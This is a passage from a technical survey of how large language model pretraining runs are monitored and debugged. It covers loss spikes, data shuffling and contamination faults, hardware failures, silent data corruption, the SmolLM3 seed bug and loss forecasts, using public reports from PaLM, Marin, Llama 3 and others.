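The claim depends on both how a team defines a spike and which steps it includes. Kimi K2's published curve shows the loss at every step without smoothing, which is good practice, but leaves out the very beginning. Step 3.5 Flash's curve, which has one spike, also omits the first steps and ends before the final decay of the learning rate. Automatic detectors can also miss problems. *EnergyCal* (2026) compares each loss with the median of the previous 101 and warns that a persistently high loss can escape detection. If the loss jumps and stays up, the median catches up after about 50 steps and the alarm stops. Such a detector would probably not have flagged the plateau in the first Trinity Large runs.

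A smooth loss curve can also result from intervention. The Ling model's training program skips updates when the loss spikes, and *Every FLOP Counts* plots the resulting smoother curve. DeepSeek-V4's program rolls training back automatically. If a team then plots only the steps that led to the final model, the spikes disappear from the curve, as most of those in the K2 Team's 375B run would have. A model that avoids damage this way may be just as good, but its curve reflects both the model and the interventions, so it can't show that the design would have been stable without them.

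Even an uninterrupted run is only one result. Suppose a given setup has a probability p of finishing without a spike. At the usual 5% level, one clean run rules out only values of p below 5%. Three clean runs of the same setup would rule out values below 37%, but the three Trinity models had different setups. The many thousands of steps within a run add some information, but they aren't independent, since problems tend to build up over time.

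A run without loss spikes shows that its final combination of design, data and settings can work at that size. This is useful to another team choosing a recipe, probably more so than a theory tested only on small models, but it gives little evidence of which choice was responsible. Of the reports on spike-free runs, Arcee's is the more useful for monitoring because it also describes the failed attempts and identifies the metric that changed when the experts collapsed.

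## Anomalies caused by training data and its order

Each training step uses new text and changes the weights, so either can cause a jump in the training loss. In the first Trinity Large runs, the problem was in the model. Near the end of Marin's 32B run, the text caused a permanent shift in the training loss, but the model was fine. Many spikes have both causes, because ordinary text can do damage when the weights are in a vulnerable state. Operators need to know the cause because a rollback can undo damage to the weights but can't fix a badly shuffled dataset.

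### PaLM's skipped batches

The loss of Google's PaLM, published in 2022, spiked roughly 20 times during training. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports that the team each time went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. According to the PaLM paper, they skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, from before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

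The PaLM team trained on the batches from around a loss spike again, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint, and saw no spike. If the text itself were harmful, it should have caused a spike there too. The team concluded that a spike requires the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model.

The replay is good evidence that the text alone was not enough to cause the spike. The evidence that the text contributed at all is weaker, because skipping several hundred batches also changes the rest of training, and any such change might have avoided the spike. With BigScience's 104B model, skipping data sometimes worked and a new random seed usually just moved the instability to another point in the run, which leaves the same doubt. A better control would have been to restart from the same checkpoint and train on the same batches in a different order.

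The 375B run in *K2-Horizon* kept spiking after restarts from step 199,500 until a deeper rollback got it past that point. The new spikes all began between steps 199,538 and 199,542, a window narrow enough to suggest that something in the text at those steps triggered them. If the data order was fixed, the same text caused no spike after the deeper rollback, when tiny rounding differences over 3,500 steps had made the weights slightly different.

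A spike can also occur with no change in the data at all. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose task is the same at every step. With a learning rate of 0.95, each step overshoots as long as

w₁² + w₂² > 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11

The loss rises tenfold within two steps. The overshooting also moves the weights towards a region where the loss curves less steeply, and they settle where the sum is 2.01, just below the limit. Searching the "data" would not reveal the cause of this spike. PaLM was far more complicated, so the example shows only that a spike followed by a full recovery can happen without bad text.

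### Why the batch before a spike often looks ordinary

Bekman and Foreman, in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, say that spikes usually come from a "bad data pocket", meaning badly shuffled text or garbage scraped from websites. But they warn that anyone who studies the batch just before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, because the problem often starts to develop many steps earlier. Large batches also take a long time to read. Bekman and Foreman compare one to a book, and Marin 32B's batches, at 33.6 million tokens each, were closer to 250 novels.

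*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* shows that ordinary text can produce an extreme loss during a spike. At the peak of a spike in a model with 162 million weights, the researchers ranked the model's predictions on validation text by their loss. The worst prediction was in a sentence about the commemoration of a war, where the model had to complete "Command" to make "Commandery". It put nearly all its probability on the ending "ible" instead, for a loss of 610. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have had a loss of 10.8. When the researchers replaced the token "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7.

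No garbage filter would remove that sentence. The model had not trained on it, so the sentence can't have caused the spike and only exposed the state of the weights.

A few such predictions can account for most of a spike's height. The batches in these experiments held 262,144 tokens, so 0.2% of a batch is about 520 tokens. If each has a loss of 100, together they add about 0.2 to the batch's average loss. That increase looks alarming on a plot, even though the other 99.8% of predictions may be nearly normal.

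The researchers also tested PaLM's remedy on a small scale. Their program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its level over the previous 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. This only delayed the spikes. The models were small, and the learning rates were far higher than anyone would use in a large run. PaLM's team went back much further and skipped far more batches, which gave the run a better chance of leaving the vulnerable region. Still, the result suggests that skipping batches more likely helped PaLM by changing the path of the weights than by removing bad text.

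Inspecting the data sometimes does pay off. AI2 found its repeated n-grams that way.

### Comparing training loss with validation loss

Validation loss is the most direct way to distinguish a change in the training text from a change in the model. The validation text stays the same throughout a run, so the loss on it changes only when the weights change.

| Training loss | Validation loss | Likely explanation |
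|---|---|---|
| Rises and stays up | Unchanged | The training text has become harder |
| Falls suddenly | Unchanged | The training text is easier, or the model has seen it before |
| Rises | Rises | The weights have got worse |
| Keeps falling | Rises | The model is memorising its training text |

Teams measure validation loss only occasionally, so a spike that lasts four steps usually begins and ends between two measurements. Validation loss also reflects a change in the model only if the validation set includes the kind of text affected. Damage to a model's Korean, for example, won't show up in a validation set of English web pages.

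Planned changes of data show how large these shifts can be. In the 375B run, the training loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase. The second phase used a new mixture with more web text, and the loss averaged 1.10 over its first 100 steps and was still 0.98 at its end, 8 trillion tokens later. Discarding Adam's averages and warming the learning rate up again may have caused some of the initial jump, but those effects would have faded long before the end of the phase, so most of the lasting difference of 0.10 must come from the text. The loss can also shift downwards. It averaged 0.65 at the end of the first mid-training stage and 0.51 at the start of the next, which had a longer context and possibly a different mixture.

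A shift of this size can cause false alarms in a monitor with fixed limits, such as the K2 Team's rollback monitor. In the second phase, the average loss never fell much below 0.98, so the monitor's first condition, ten consecutive losses above 0.97, would have been met most of the time. A single noisy step above 1.2 could then have triggered a rollback. The K2 Team notes that operators must reset such limits when the loss level changes.

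### The shift in Marin 32B's training loss

The cooldown in Marin's 32B run began at step 160,000 and was due to end at step 192,000. In this final phase, the team lowers the learning rate and adds higher-quality data. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a different level and stayed there, although nobody had changed the data mixture at that point. The validation losses did not move.

This was a structural anomaly by the first of the tests, because the loss never returned to its trend. Someone who saw only the training curve might well have blamed the model, especially after the spikes earlier in the run. Marin's team concluded from the flat validation losses that the data had changed, and it had already begun to suspect its shuffling method.

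A large run can't easily shuffle trillions of tokens on disk, so the training program calculates which piece of data to read next. For a dataset with N pieces, Marin used the rule

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where x counts the pieces read so far and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor, the rule reads every piece exactly once. It is quick and needs no stored list. But it just walks through the dataset in steps of a, so the result depends heavily on a.

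Suppose a code dataset has 1,000 documents in storage order, with numbers 0–599 in Python and 600–999 in Java. With b = 0 and batches of ten, two choices of a give very different first batches:

| Step a | Documents in the first batch | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 | 10 | 0 |
| 387 | 0, 387, 774, 161, 548, 935, 322, 709, 96, 483 | 7 | 3 |

With a step of a = 3, the first 20 batches contain only Python and the next 13 contain almost only Java. The program then returns to the beginning of the dataset. A very large step is just as bad. With a = 997, the program starts with documents 0, 997, 994 and 991, so it moves backwards through the dataset in steps of 3.

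If Java is harder to predict than Python, the training loss rises when the data switches from Python to Java, even though the model is still improving. Marin's loss shifted only once, about 30,000 training steps into the cooldown. That would fit a stride through the data so small that one pass through some dataset took about as long as the cooldown, but the team's retrospective doesn't give the stride.

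Marin was partly protected against this because its training program, Levanter, draws from each dataset separately. The proportion of code to web text therefore stays the same however badly each dataset is shuffled, and the clumping could happen only within a dataset.

### The Feistel shuffle

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a Feistel shuffle. This method splits a document's number into two halves and mixes them over several rounds. With 16 documents, each half can be a digit L or R from 0 to 3, so that the number is 4·L + R. In a simplified version, one round replaces (L, R) with

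(R, (L + F(R)) mod 4)

where F is any fixed table of numbers. Take F(0) = 3, F(1) = 1, F(2) = 1 and F(3) = 2. The neighbouring documents 4, 5, 6 and 7 then move to positions 0, 6, 10 and 15. A program can always undo the round, since the new pair still contains R and therefore reveals F(R), so no two documents land in the same position. Further rounds with other tables mix the order more thoroughly. Like the old rule, this needs no stored list.

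In the repeated cooldown, the training loss didn't shift and all the validation losses were lower. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the new shuffle fixed the problem completely.

The team also replaced one set of mathematical texts and later added Python code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shuffle. These changes could explain much of the better validation loss, but they are a less likely explanation for the missing shift. The replaced mathematical texts made up only about 1.1% of the old mixture, so the loss on them would have had to change by about 4.6 to move the average loss by 0.05. The shuffle also works in a way that would be expected to produce exactly this kind of anomaly.

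The old shuffle alone probably did not cause the run's earlier spikes, since it was still in use during the 80,000 spike-free steps after the team added QK-norm.

### Test questions in the training data

The first cooldown had another data fault, which the team found through a benchmark. The model did well on most other tests but scored 54.7% on the mathematics test GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with.

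The cause was contamination, meaning test questions had got into the training data. One of the mathematics datasets included a file of GSM8K test items. The team had already changed its preparation code to leave the file out, but the cluster still held a copy from before the change.

Contamination normally raises a test score, but here it probably lowered the score because of formatting. The standard version of the test includes worked examples in the prompt, with tags such as "<<16-7=9>>" after each calculation. The contaminated file had the same problems without these tags. The model had apparently fit the untagged text so closely that the tags hurt its performance, and it did much better when the prompt left them out.

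When the team repeated the cooldown without the contaminated file, the score rose to 69.1%. Better mathematics data probably accounts for part of the gain, since the score on MATH also rose, from 10.4% to 15.3%. MATH is a harder test, and the team had no reason to think it was contaminated.

The training loss could hardly have revealed this fault, because GSM8K's test set has only about 1,300 questions, or perhaps 200,000 tokens with their answers, which is less than 1% of one Marin batch. The team was also lucky that the file's format differed from the standard prompt. If it had matched, the score would probably have been too high instead of too low, and a good score is much less likely to be investigated.

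### Long documents that fill neighbouring batches

Data can clump together even when documents are perfectly shuffled, because long documents are split into several sequences. Hugging Face had this problem between the first and second launches of SmolLM3's main run. The team had replaced its data loader and noticed that the loss curve looked noisier, which reminded them of a bug from years earlier. They found that the new loader read each document's sequences one after another, so a single long, low-quality code file could fill a batch and cause a loss spike.

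Even moderately long files add noise to the loss. SmolLM3's batches held about 576 sequences. If every document supplied ten consecutive sequences, a batch would contain text from only about 58 documents. If sequences from the same document were also about equally hard to predict, the random variation in the average loss would be about 3.2 (√10) times as large as if every sequence came from a different document.

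The team shuffled the sequences themselves, which took about an hour, and the loss curve was smooth after the relaunch. This is strong evidence for the cause because the engineers had found the fault in the code before fixing it.

Arcee worried about the same problem during the training of Trinity Large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes a measure of it called batch heterogeneity. The program splits each batch into smaller microbatches and calculates

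BatchHet = (highest microbatch loss) − (average microbatch loss)

If four microbatches have losses of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the highest loss is 0.1 above the average. If the last one instead contains only a long, strange document and has a loss of 4.0, the average rises to about 2.5 and the gap to about 1.5. The gap therefore reacts much more strongly than the ordinary loss curve to odd text in one part of a batch.

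Arcee's remedy keeps thousands of documents open at once. To fill a sequence, the program picks one at random, reads from where it last stopped, and picks another if there is room. In a small experiment, this reduced BatchHet by 46%, which would otherwise have required batches seven times as large. The gradient norm also had far fewer extreme values. Its kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, fell from 187 to 14.6 (a normal distribution has 3).

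The team added the new method to the main run just before the third and last phase of pretraining. BatchHet fell by a factor of 4.2, and the variance of the loss between steps fell by a factor of 2.4. The data mixture also changed in that phase, so these drops can't be attributed to the method alone, but the controlled experiment also suggests that the method helps. The team suspects that unbalanced batches contribute to instability in larger models, but it hasn't tested this directly.

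### Separate losses for each dataset

BatchHet shows that part of a batch is unusual, but not which kind of text is responsible. Plotting a separate loss curve for each dataset can show this. Hugging Face plotted two for IDEFICS-80B, one for cm4, a dataset of web pages with text and images, and one for pmd, a dataset of images with captions. The captions were much easier to predict, so the pmd curve was lower throughout.

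Bekman and Foreman don't explain why the two losses sometimes spiked together and sometimes separately. When both spike at once, the likely cause is something they share, such as the weights, the optimizer or a faulty machine. Bad text in one dataset could still have been the trigger. In that case, the loss on that dataset would rise first and the other would rise one step later, after the harmful update, but only a log of every step can show this order.

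When training loss jumps on only one dataset, the simplest explanation is strange text in that dataset, and the loss should fall again as soon as training moves past that text. If the loss stays high, the model may have lost an ability that only this dataset requires. Validation loss on the same kind of data would distinguish the two explanations.

The average loss can also change while the loss on each dataset stays the same. If the losses on two datasets are 2.5 and 1.5 and each supplies half the tokens, the average is 2.0. If the harder dataset's share rises to 60%, the average becomes 2.1 with no change in the model or in the difficulty of either dataset.

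It is unclear whether the operators acted on these curves. Victor Sanh, an IDEFICS developer, said in a summer-school talk that the 80B run needed 11 rollbacks over 35,000 steps, about one every 3,200 steps. The loss recovered quickly from some spikes and diverged after others. Bekman and Foreman don't connect any rollback to a single dataset's curve. The operators clearly watched the separate losses but may have based their decisions on the average.

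Public curves of training loss by dataset are rare, and the clearest example comes from IDEFICS-80B. One practical obstacle is that these curves are noisy for small datasets. The smallest dataset in Marin 32B's main mixture supplied 0.5% of the data, or about 41 of the 8,192 sequences in a batch. A loss averaged over so few sequences varies about 14 times as much as the loss on the whole batch, so an operator would have to smooth it over many steps. Smoothing would hide short spikes, but a lasting shift like Marin's would still be visible, and separate curves could have shown which dataset was badly shuffled.

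Some methods for choosing a data mixture act on these losses automatically. DoReMi, which *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes, calculates an excess loss for each kind of text, or domain:

excess loss = loss of the model − loss of a reference model

DoReMi then gives more weight to the domains with the largest excess loss, which is the loss minus the reference loss. Subtracting the reference loss matters because a raw loss mostly reflects how predictable a domain is, as with the captions in pmd. But a large run reads most text only once, so the excess losses are noisy and the weights can swing back and forth. Hugging Face tried DoReMi in earlier projects and found that it tended to recommend proportions close to the sizes of the datasets and did no better than careful manual tests.

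Hugging Face has also used losses on individual examples after training. It gave the company Nomic the loss on each example in a sample of about 10% of IDEFICS's training data. Nomic arranged the examples on a map by similarity, which exposed several previously unnoticed errors, but too late to change the run.

Hugging Face relies on benchmarks for each domain to decide on changes during a run. When SmolLM2 fell behind its targets in mathematics and code, the team built new datasets for both and added them while the model was still training.

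## Hardware faults, software bugs and the comparisons that exposed them

Bad data and unstable weights get most of the discussion in the public records, but broken machines stopped training far more often, and operators spent much of their time finding and replacing them. A machine that crashes is fairly easy to deal with, but it is harder to notice one that keeps running and returns wrong numbers, or a bug that makes a model learn badly while its loss curve stays smooth. To detect either, an operator needs something to compare the run with.

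### How often machines stop a run

Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 hosts (machines, normally with eight GPUs each) during OPT-175B's two months of training. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests, removed any hosts that failed, and resumed from the last checkpoint. The run used 992 GPUs, enough to fill 124 such hosts, so the team replaced nearly as many hosts as it was using at any one time.

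Zhang and colleagues also estimate that there were 70 or more automatic restarts. They inferred this from the difference between the number of hosts replaced and the number of manual restarts, which assumes about one host per restart. If the tests in one manual restart flagged several machines, there were fewer automatic restarts. Taken at face value, the manual and automatic figures add up to a hardware restart every 14 hours, on top of the restarts for loss divergences.

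Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models gives a more precise count for the 405B model. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected stop every three hours. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work by staff.

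That paper attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives their share as 30.1%, a widely repeated figure that should be 35.3%. The mistake must be in the percentage, because the counts for all causes add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. GPU memory caused another 72 interruptions, so GPUs and their memory together account for just over half.

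Meta's hardware seems to have become more reliable per GPU between the OPT-175B and Llama 3 runs. OPT-175B had one hardware restart per 600 GPU-days, and Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 2,100 GPU-days (16,384 GPUs for 54 days). At OPT's rate, the Llama 3 cluster would have stopped about every 52 minutes.

### Finding the broken machine

BigScience's 13B run shows how one bad GPU can disrupt training when a team lacks good tools for dealing with it. In August 2021, a training job crashed after many hours with an uncorrectable memory error. Nobody was around to notice, and the scheduler started the next job on the same faulty machine, where it crashed immediately with an out-of-memory message. The supercomputer's administrators later confirmed the fault. The next job happened to run on other machines, and training continued.

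The team could have told the scheduler to avoid the machine, but the error messages didn't identify it. They fixed this by including each machine's name in the name of its log file.

The same run had a watchdog script much like BLOOM's later pulse script. On August 8 a job ended on schedule at 1:00 a.m. with no other job queued to replace it. The watchdog raised alerts at 1:49 and 2:49. By 3:56 a new job was in the queue, with an estimated start more than three days away, though these estimates were usually too pessimistic. At first the alerts went only to a log file, and the team later set them up to go out by email. Much of the time lost in this run was spent waiting for machines, which the learning curves could not show.

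ByteDance's MegaScale system, which the company described in 2024, automates this work for runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Every machine regularly sends a central program a heartbeat message containing its address, the state of its training process and its recent network traffic. If a heartbeat is missing or shows an error, the program pauses the run, tests the machines, replaces those that fail and resumes from a checkpoint. Network traffic normally follows the same pattern at every training step, so a break in the pattern probably means that something has stalled, even if every process still appears to be running.

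Slow machines are harder to find than dead ones. All the machines have to exchange results before a step can finish, so everyone waits for the slowest. A falling throughput curve reveals that the run has slowed down, but timing the whole step on each machine won't locate the cause, since they all finish together. MegaScale instead times the parts of a step that each machine completes before it has to wait for others. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines took roughly 10% longer over the same calculation. On 12,288 GPUs, or 1,536 machines, that would be about eight slow ones, and the chance of having none would be

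0.995¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 0.05%

A run of this size is therefore almost certain to contain a slow machine unless somebody looks for it.

Accounts of the Marin project differ on how much work interruptions create. Its 32B model trained partly on chips that Google could reclaim at any time, and the Google Open Source Blog describes the resulting interruptions as predictable and easy to recover from. But Hall recalls that one full-time employee was not enough to look after that run. For the 535B model, recovery from hardware failures was automatic, and the team never set up a pager for on-call staff.

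### Machines that calculate wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces a wrong result without raising an error. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the AI company Adept encountered it. The loss in a large run suddenly became NaN. The engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the loss curve looked identical until a NaN appeared at a different step.

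That was suspicious, but healthy runs can differ slightly too. Processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, so the order of addition can vary, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds back down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Adept therefore switched to a deterministic mode, which fixes the order of the calculations so that healthy machines always produce the same result. The repeated runs now matched exactly up to the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. Then, instead of a NaN, one run produced a loss slightly different from that of all the previous runs.

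A fault in the code, the data or the weights would have repeated at the same step, so the cause had to be in the hardware. The slightly wrong loss was the more worrying symptom, because nobody would have noticed it in an ordinary run. The memory had error-correcting codes, which repair one flipped bit and stop the program on two, but their counters showed nothing unusual. The error arose in a part of the hardware that these codes don't protect.

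To find the faulty machine, the engineers ran the deterministic job separately on every machine, and one gave a different answer within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the main job ran for weeks without a NaN. This is much better evidence of a hardware fault than a restart that happens to work, because the team had seen the machine make errors before removing it. In Adept's later experience, machines that failed this test usually did so within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000. A test that only multiplied matrices sometimes missed the fault, because real training uses more of the machine.

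Adept also added a check that works during training. In data-parallel training, each machine holds a copy of the weights and calculates a gradient on its own share of the batch. The machines add up their gradients and then all make the same update, so their copies should stay identical. Every so often, each machine calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all its weights and optimizer averages, and the machines compare the results. Whether this catches an error depends on where it happens:

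| Where the error occurs | Effect on the copies | Do the checksums differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating one machine's gradient | All wrong in the same way | No |
| Adding up the gradients | All wrong in the same way | No |
| Passing the finished sum around | Several wrong in the same way | Yes |
| Updating the weights | One wrong | Yes |

Elsen and colleagues once found that about a third of the machines had the same checksum, which differed from the checksum on the rest. Independent faults were very unlikely to have produced the same wrong value. The machines pass the finished sum from one to the next in a ring, so a single corrupted transfer would spread to every machine after it.

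The check needs duplicate copies, which many large runs don't keep. Meta, for instance, divided OPT-175B's Adam averages among all its machines, so there was no second copy to compare. Elsen and colleagues argue that a machine that makes undetectable errors will probably also make detectable ones, and that once the team detects one, it can roll back far enough to be safe. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how far back the team needs to go.

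### Fifteen faulty machines and their healthy partners

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues from Harvard and Amazon Web Services, measures how such machines affect a model. The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests by producing wrong results. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both with deterministic software. Healthy machines always produced identical results, so every difference within a pair came from the fault.

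In the first experiment, the program compared the two machines after each attention and feed-forward calculation, then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in the forward attention calculation, while several got fewer than one in a billion wrong. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

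The second experiment corrected the weights only at the end of each step, which isolated the effect on the gradient. The faulty gradient never differed from the correct one by more than 5.1% of the correct gradient's length, and on 12 machines the difference stayed below 2%. An operator would not have noticed these differences on a plot of the gradient norm. In a large run the effect would normally be smaller still, because one machine supplies only a small part of each batch.

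In the third experiment, the researchers left the errors uncorrected. The faulty machines' loss curves were practically identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine's weights matched its partner's exactly for about 450 steps and then drifted away quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made millions of times as many errors as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift and that training amplifies it.

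Drift of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 7B model on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of them, CosmosQA, shuffling the training data with a different random seed changed 6.7% of the answers. Fine-tuning on the faulty machines changed at most 6.2%, with one exception.

In that exception, three faulty machines had loss spikes while training on CosmosQA. On two, the loss recovered, and the models scored 90.3%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine. On the third, the spike came near the end of training, and the model scored zero. Silent corruption can therefore cause a loss spike that looks like any other. We can't infer from this experiment how many of the spikes in public logs had this cause, since the researchers saw no spikes in their pretraining tests, which used smaller models and far fewer steps than a real run.

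Ma and colleagues tried the obvious software check on the model's linear layers, but it worked badly. For a matrix product C = A·B, the row sums of C should equal A times the row sums of B, apart from rounding. They ran the check in fp32 because it can't be used in bf16, and it flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 machines. They suggest repeating part of the calculation on a spare machine instead, an approach similar to one Google used for its Gemini models.

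Frequent checks can also suppress the fault. One machine made errors very rarely when the program compared every calculation, but made them at every step when the program compared results only once per step. The frequent comparisons left the processors less busy, and these faults often appear only under heavy load. A quick diagnostic on an idle machine may miss them for the same reason.

Detected cases of silent corruption are uncommon but regular. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions from it in 54 days of Llama 3's training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's training. Both figures exclude undetected cases.

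Deterministic software makes it much easier to investigate a suspicious step. In *Levanter*, Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) describe Marin's training library as giving exactly the same results for the same configuration, even after an interruption. If an operator repeats a step and the result changes, a machine is probably at fault, whereas if a spike recurs exactly, the operator can concentrate on the weights, the data and the code. Without determinism, ordinary rounding differences make these cases hard to tell apart, and most of the older logs don't allow the test.

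### The seed bug in SmolLM3

Repeating a step can't expose a bug that gives the same wrong result each time. Hugging Face describes a bug of this kind in SmolLM3 in its 2025 training playbook. The team regularly compared the model's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, after the same amount of training. At about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was behind SmolLM2, although it had more parameters and better data. Its scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have been.

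The engineers had already tested the changes in design and data, so few possible causes remained. One was tensor parallelism, which splits each large weight matrix across several GPUs. The team had split SmolLM3 across two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. They trained a 1.7B model twice with SmolLM3's settings, once with the split and once without. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores.

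The engineers found the cause by comparing the weights of the two versions. Both GPUs used the same random seed to draw their starting weights, so their parts of the model began with related values instead of independent ones.

It is easy to see why this could matter. Suppose the two GPUs start with identical halves of a feed-forward layer. Each half multiplies the input x by weights A, applies a function f and multiplies the result by weights B. The layer then computes

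B·f(A·x) + B·f(A·x) = 2·B·f(A·x)

which is what a layer half as wide could do. Both halves also receive the same gradients, so training never makes them different. In this extreme case, a 3B model would have little more useful capacity than a model half its size, which would fit the disappointing comparison with SmolLM2. Hugging Face describes the effect more mildly, as correlated starting weights that made training less efficient, so the duplication may not have been complete.

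The team gave each GPU its own seed and repeated the small comparison, and the two versions matched. It then restarted the main run from the beginning rather than from a checkpoint, because every checkpoint descended from the same bad starting weights. The discarded trillion tokens were about 9% of the planned total. Training on them had taken the whole cluster about 52 hours, at 14,000 tokens per second on each of its 384 GPUs.

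The cause is unusually well established for a fault in a large run, because the engineers reproduced the problem in a small model and saw it disappear when they changed one thing. They had missed it in earlier experiments because the 3B test models also used tensor parallelism. The fault affected both sides of each comparison equally, so the differences between them still made sense. A direct check of the starting weights would have revealed the problem before the first step.

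Other bugs are so rare that a short test will almost certainly miss them. While preparing Marin's 535B run, Dial found that the norm of the output layer's weights collapsed on GPUs about once in 10,000 steps, and in only one run out of ten. The program was miscalculating a norm across several GPUs. A 2,000-step test would have had less than a 2% chance of showing the collapse, but an affected run of 390,000 steps could have had about 39 collapses. Dial used the new machines as much as possible in the month before launch and looked through many plots by hand, including ones with no obvious connection to a known problem.

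Marin found another weakness by testing learning rates above the planned one. It was trying an optimizer that holds the size of weight matrices fixed, and at first applied it to the embeddings as well. This looked fine at the planned rate, where the largest spike in the embedding gradient was about six times the median. At a rate 20% higher than planned, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at 40% higher, it was about 700 times. Testing only the planned rate would not have revealed how small the margin was. The team went back to an ordinary optimizer for the embeddings.

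### A forecast registered before launch

SmolLM3's team had an earlier model, trained on a similar recipe, to compare against. A team training its largest model so far has no such model, but it can predict the loss from smaller runs. Marin publishes its predictions before launch. In spring 2026 it started training a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active for each token, and *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252.

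Hall and Dial both put the result within 1% of the forecast, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. According to a summary published alongside Liang's post, the run beat its forecast, which would narrow the range to between 2.23 and 2.252. Dial also reports that the run had no loss spikes. The result is good evidence against a large hidden fault, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one whose effect was within the 1% margin.

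To see how much, suppose that 1.75 of a loss of 2.25 is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that the remaining 0.5 shrinks in proportion to compute⁻⁰·¹⁵. These are rough but realistic values. A bug that wasted half the compute would raise the loss by

0.5 · (2⁰·¹⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.055

or 2.4%, which a forecast accurate to 1% should expose. A bug that wasted a quarter of the compute would raise it by only about 1%, and the team could easily mistake that for an ordinary forecasting error.

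Forecasts can be more precise than this. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that Marin predicted the final loss of an earlier 25B model within 0.2%, using smaller runs with 300 times less compute. By the same rough calculation, a 0.2% error corresponds to about 6% of the compute. But that model was a conventional one without experts, and this precision has to be established again for each new design.

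The smaller runs also have to be free of the fault for the forecast to expose it. If they share the fault, the forecast will include its effect and the large run will appear to be on target, just as SmolLM3's test models all looked reasonable when compared with each other. Forecasts are best at exposing faults that appear only at full scale, such as an error in code that the small runs never used.

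Changes during the run weaken the comparison further. For the 535B model, Open Athena published a forecast of the final score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text from many sources. The team planned to keep improving the model during training, so it treated the forecast as a minimum. If the changes improved the score by 3% and a bug worsened it by 2%, the model would still beat its forecast, and nobody would have a reason to look for the bug.

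## Activation and weight statistics recovered from saved checkpoints

Saved checkpoints allow a much closer look at a run than a forecast, which compares the run with one expected number. Each checkpoint contains every weight the model had when it was saved, so even months later, anyone with the files can pass text through it and calculate statistics that the operators never logged. This works well for problems that build up over thousands of steps but seldom helps with sudden ones.

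### Shrinking activations and growing outliers in OLMo 7B 0724

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, studied a close relative of OLMo-0424 that had also been unstable. Merrill cut 500 documents to 2,048 tokens each, passed them through checkpoints from the whole run, and recorded every layer's activations. Because the text was always the same, any change in the activations had to come from the weights. Activation norms logged during training, such as those Meta used for OPT-175B, also vary with the text in each batch.

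The typical size of the weights fell throughout training. So did the activation norms, except in the last layer, where they levelled off. Meta's engineers had worried about growing activation norms, but an alarm for growth would not have triggered here.

A few values went the other way. Merrill used two measures of such outliers. For a vector θ with n entries, they are

max-sparsity = max|θᵢ| / median|θᵢ|

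norm-sparsity = √n · ‖θ‖₂ / ‖θ‖₁

where ‖θ‖₂ is the vector's length and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. Both equal 1 if all entries have the same magnitude. For 4,096 entries drawn from a bell curve, they are about 5.5 and 1.25. If ten entries are 30 times as large as the others, which are all equal, they are 30 and 1.67. The first measure depends on a single extreme value, and the second on how much the outliers contribute to the whole.

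The max-sparsity of the weights rose during training. Their norm-sparsity fell at first and began to rise after about 40,000 steps, except in the embedding layer, where it rose almost from the start. Both measures rose early in training for the activations, most of all in the embedding layer and the layers just after it. By the end, ten activations in the embedding layer exceeded the range seen at initialisation, while no layer beyond layer 12 had more than one such activation.

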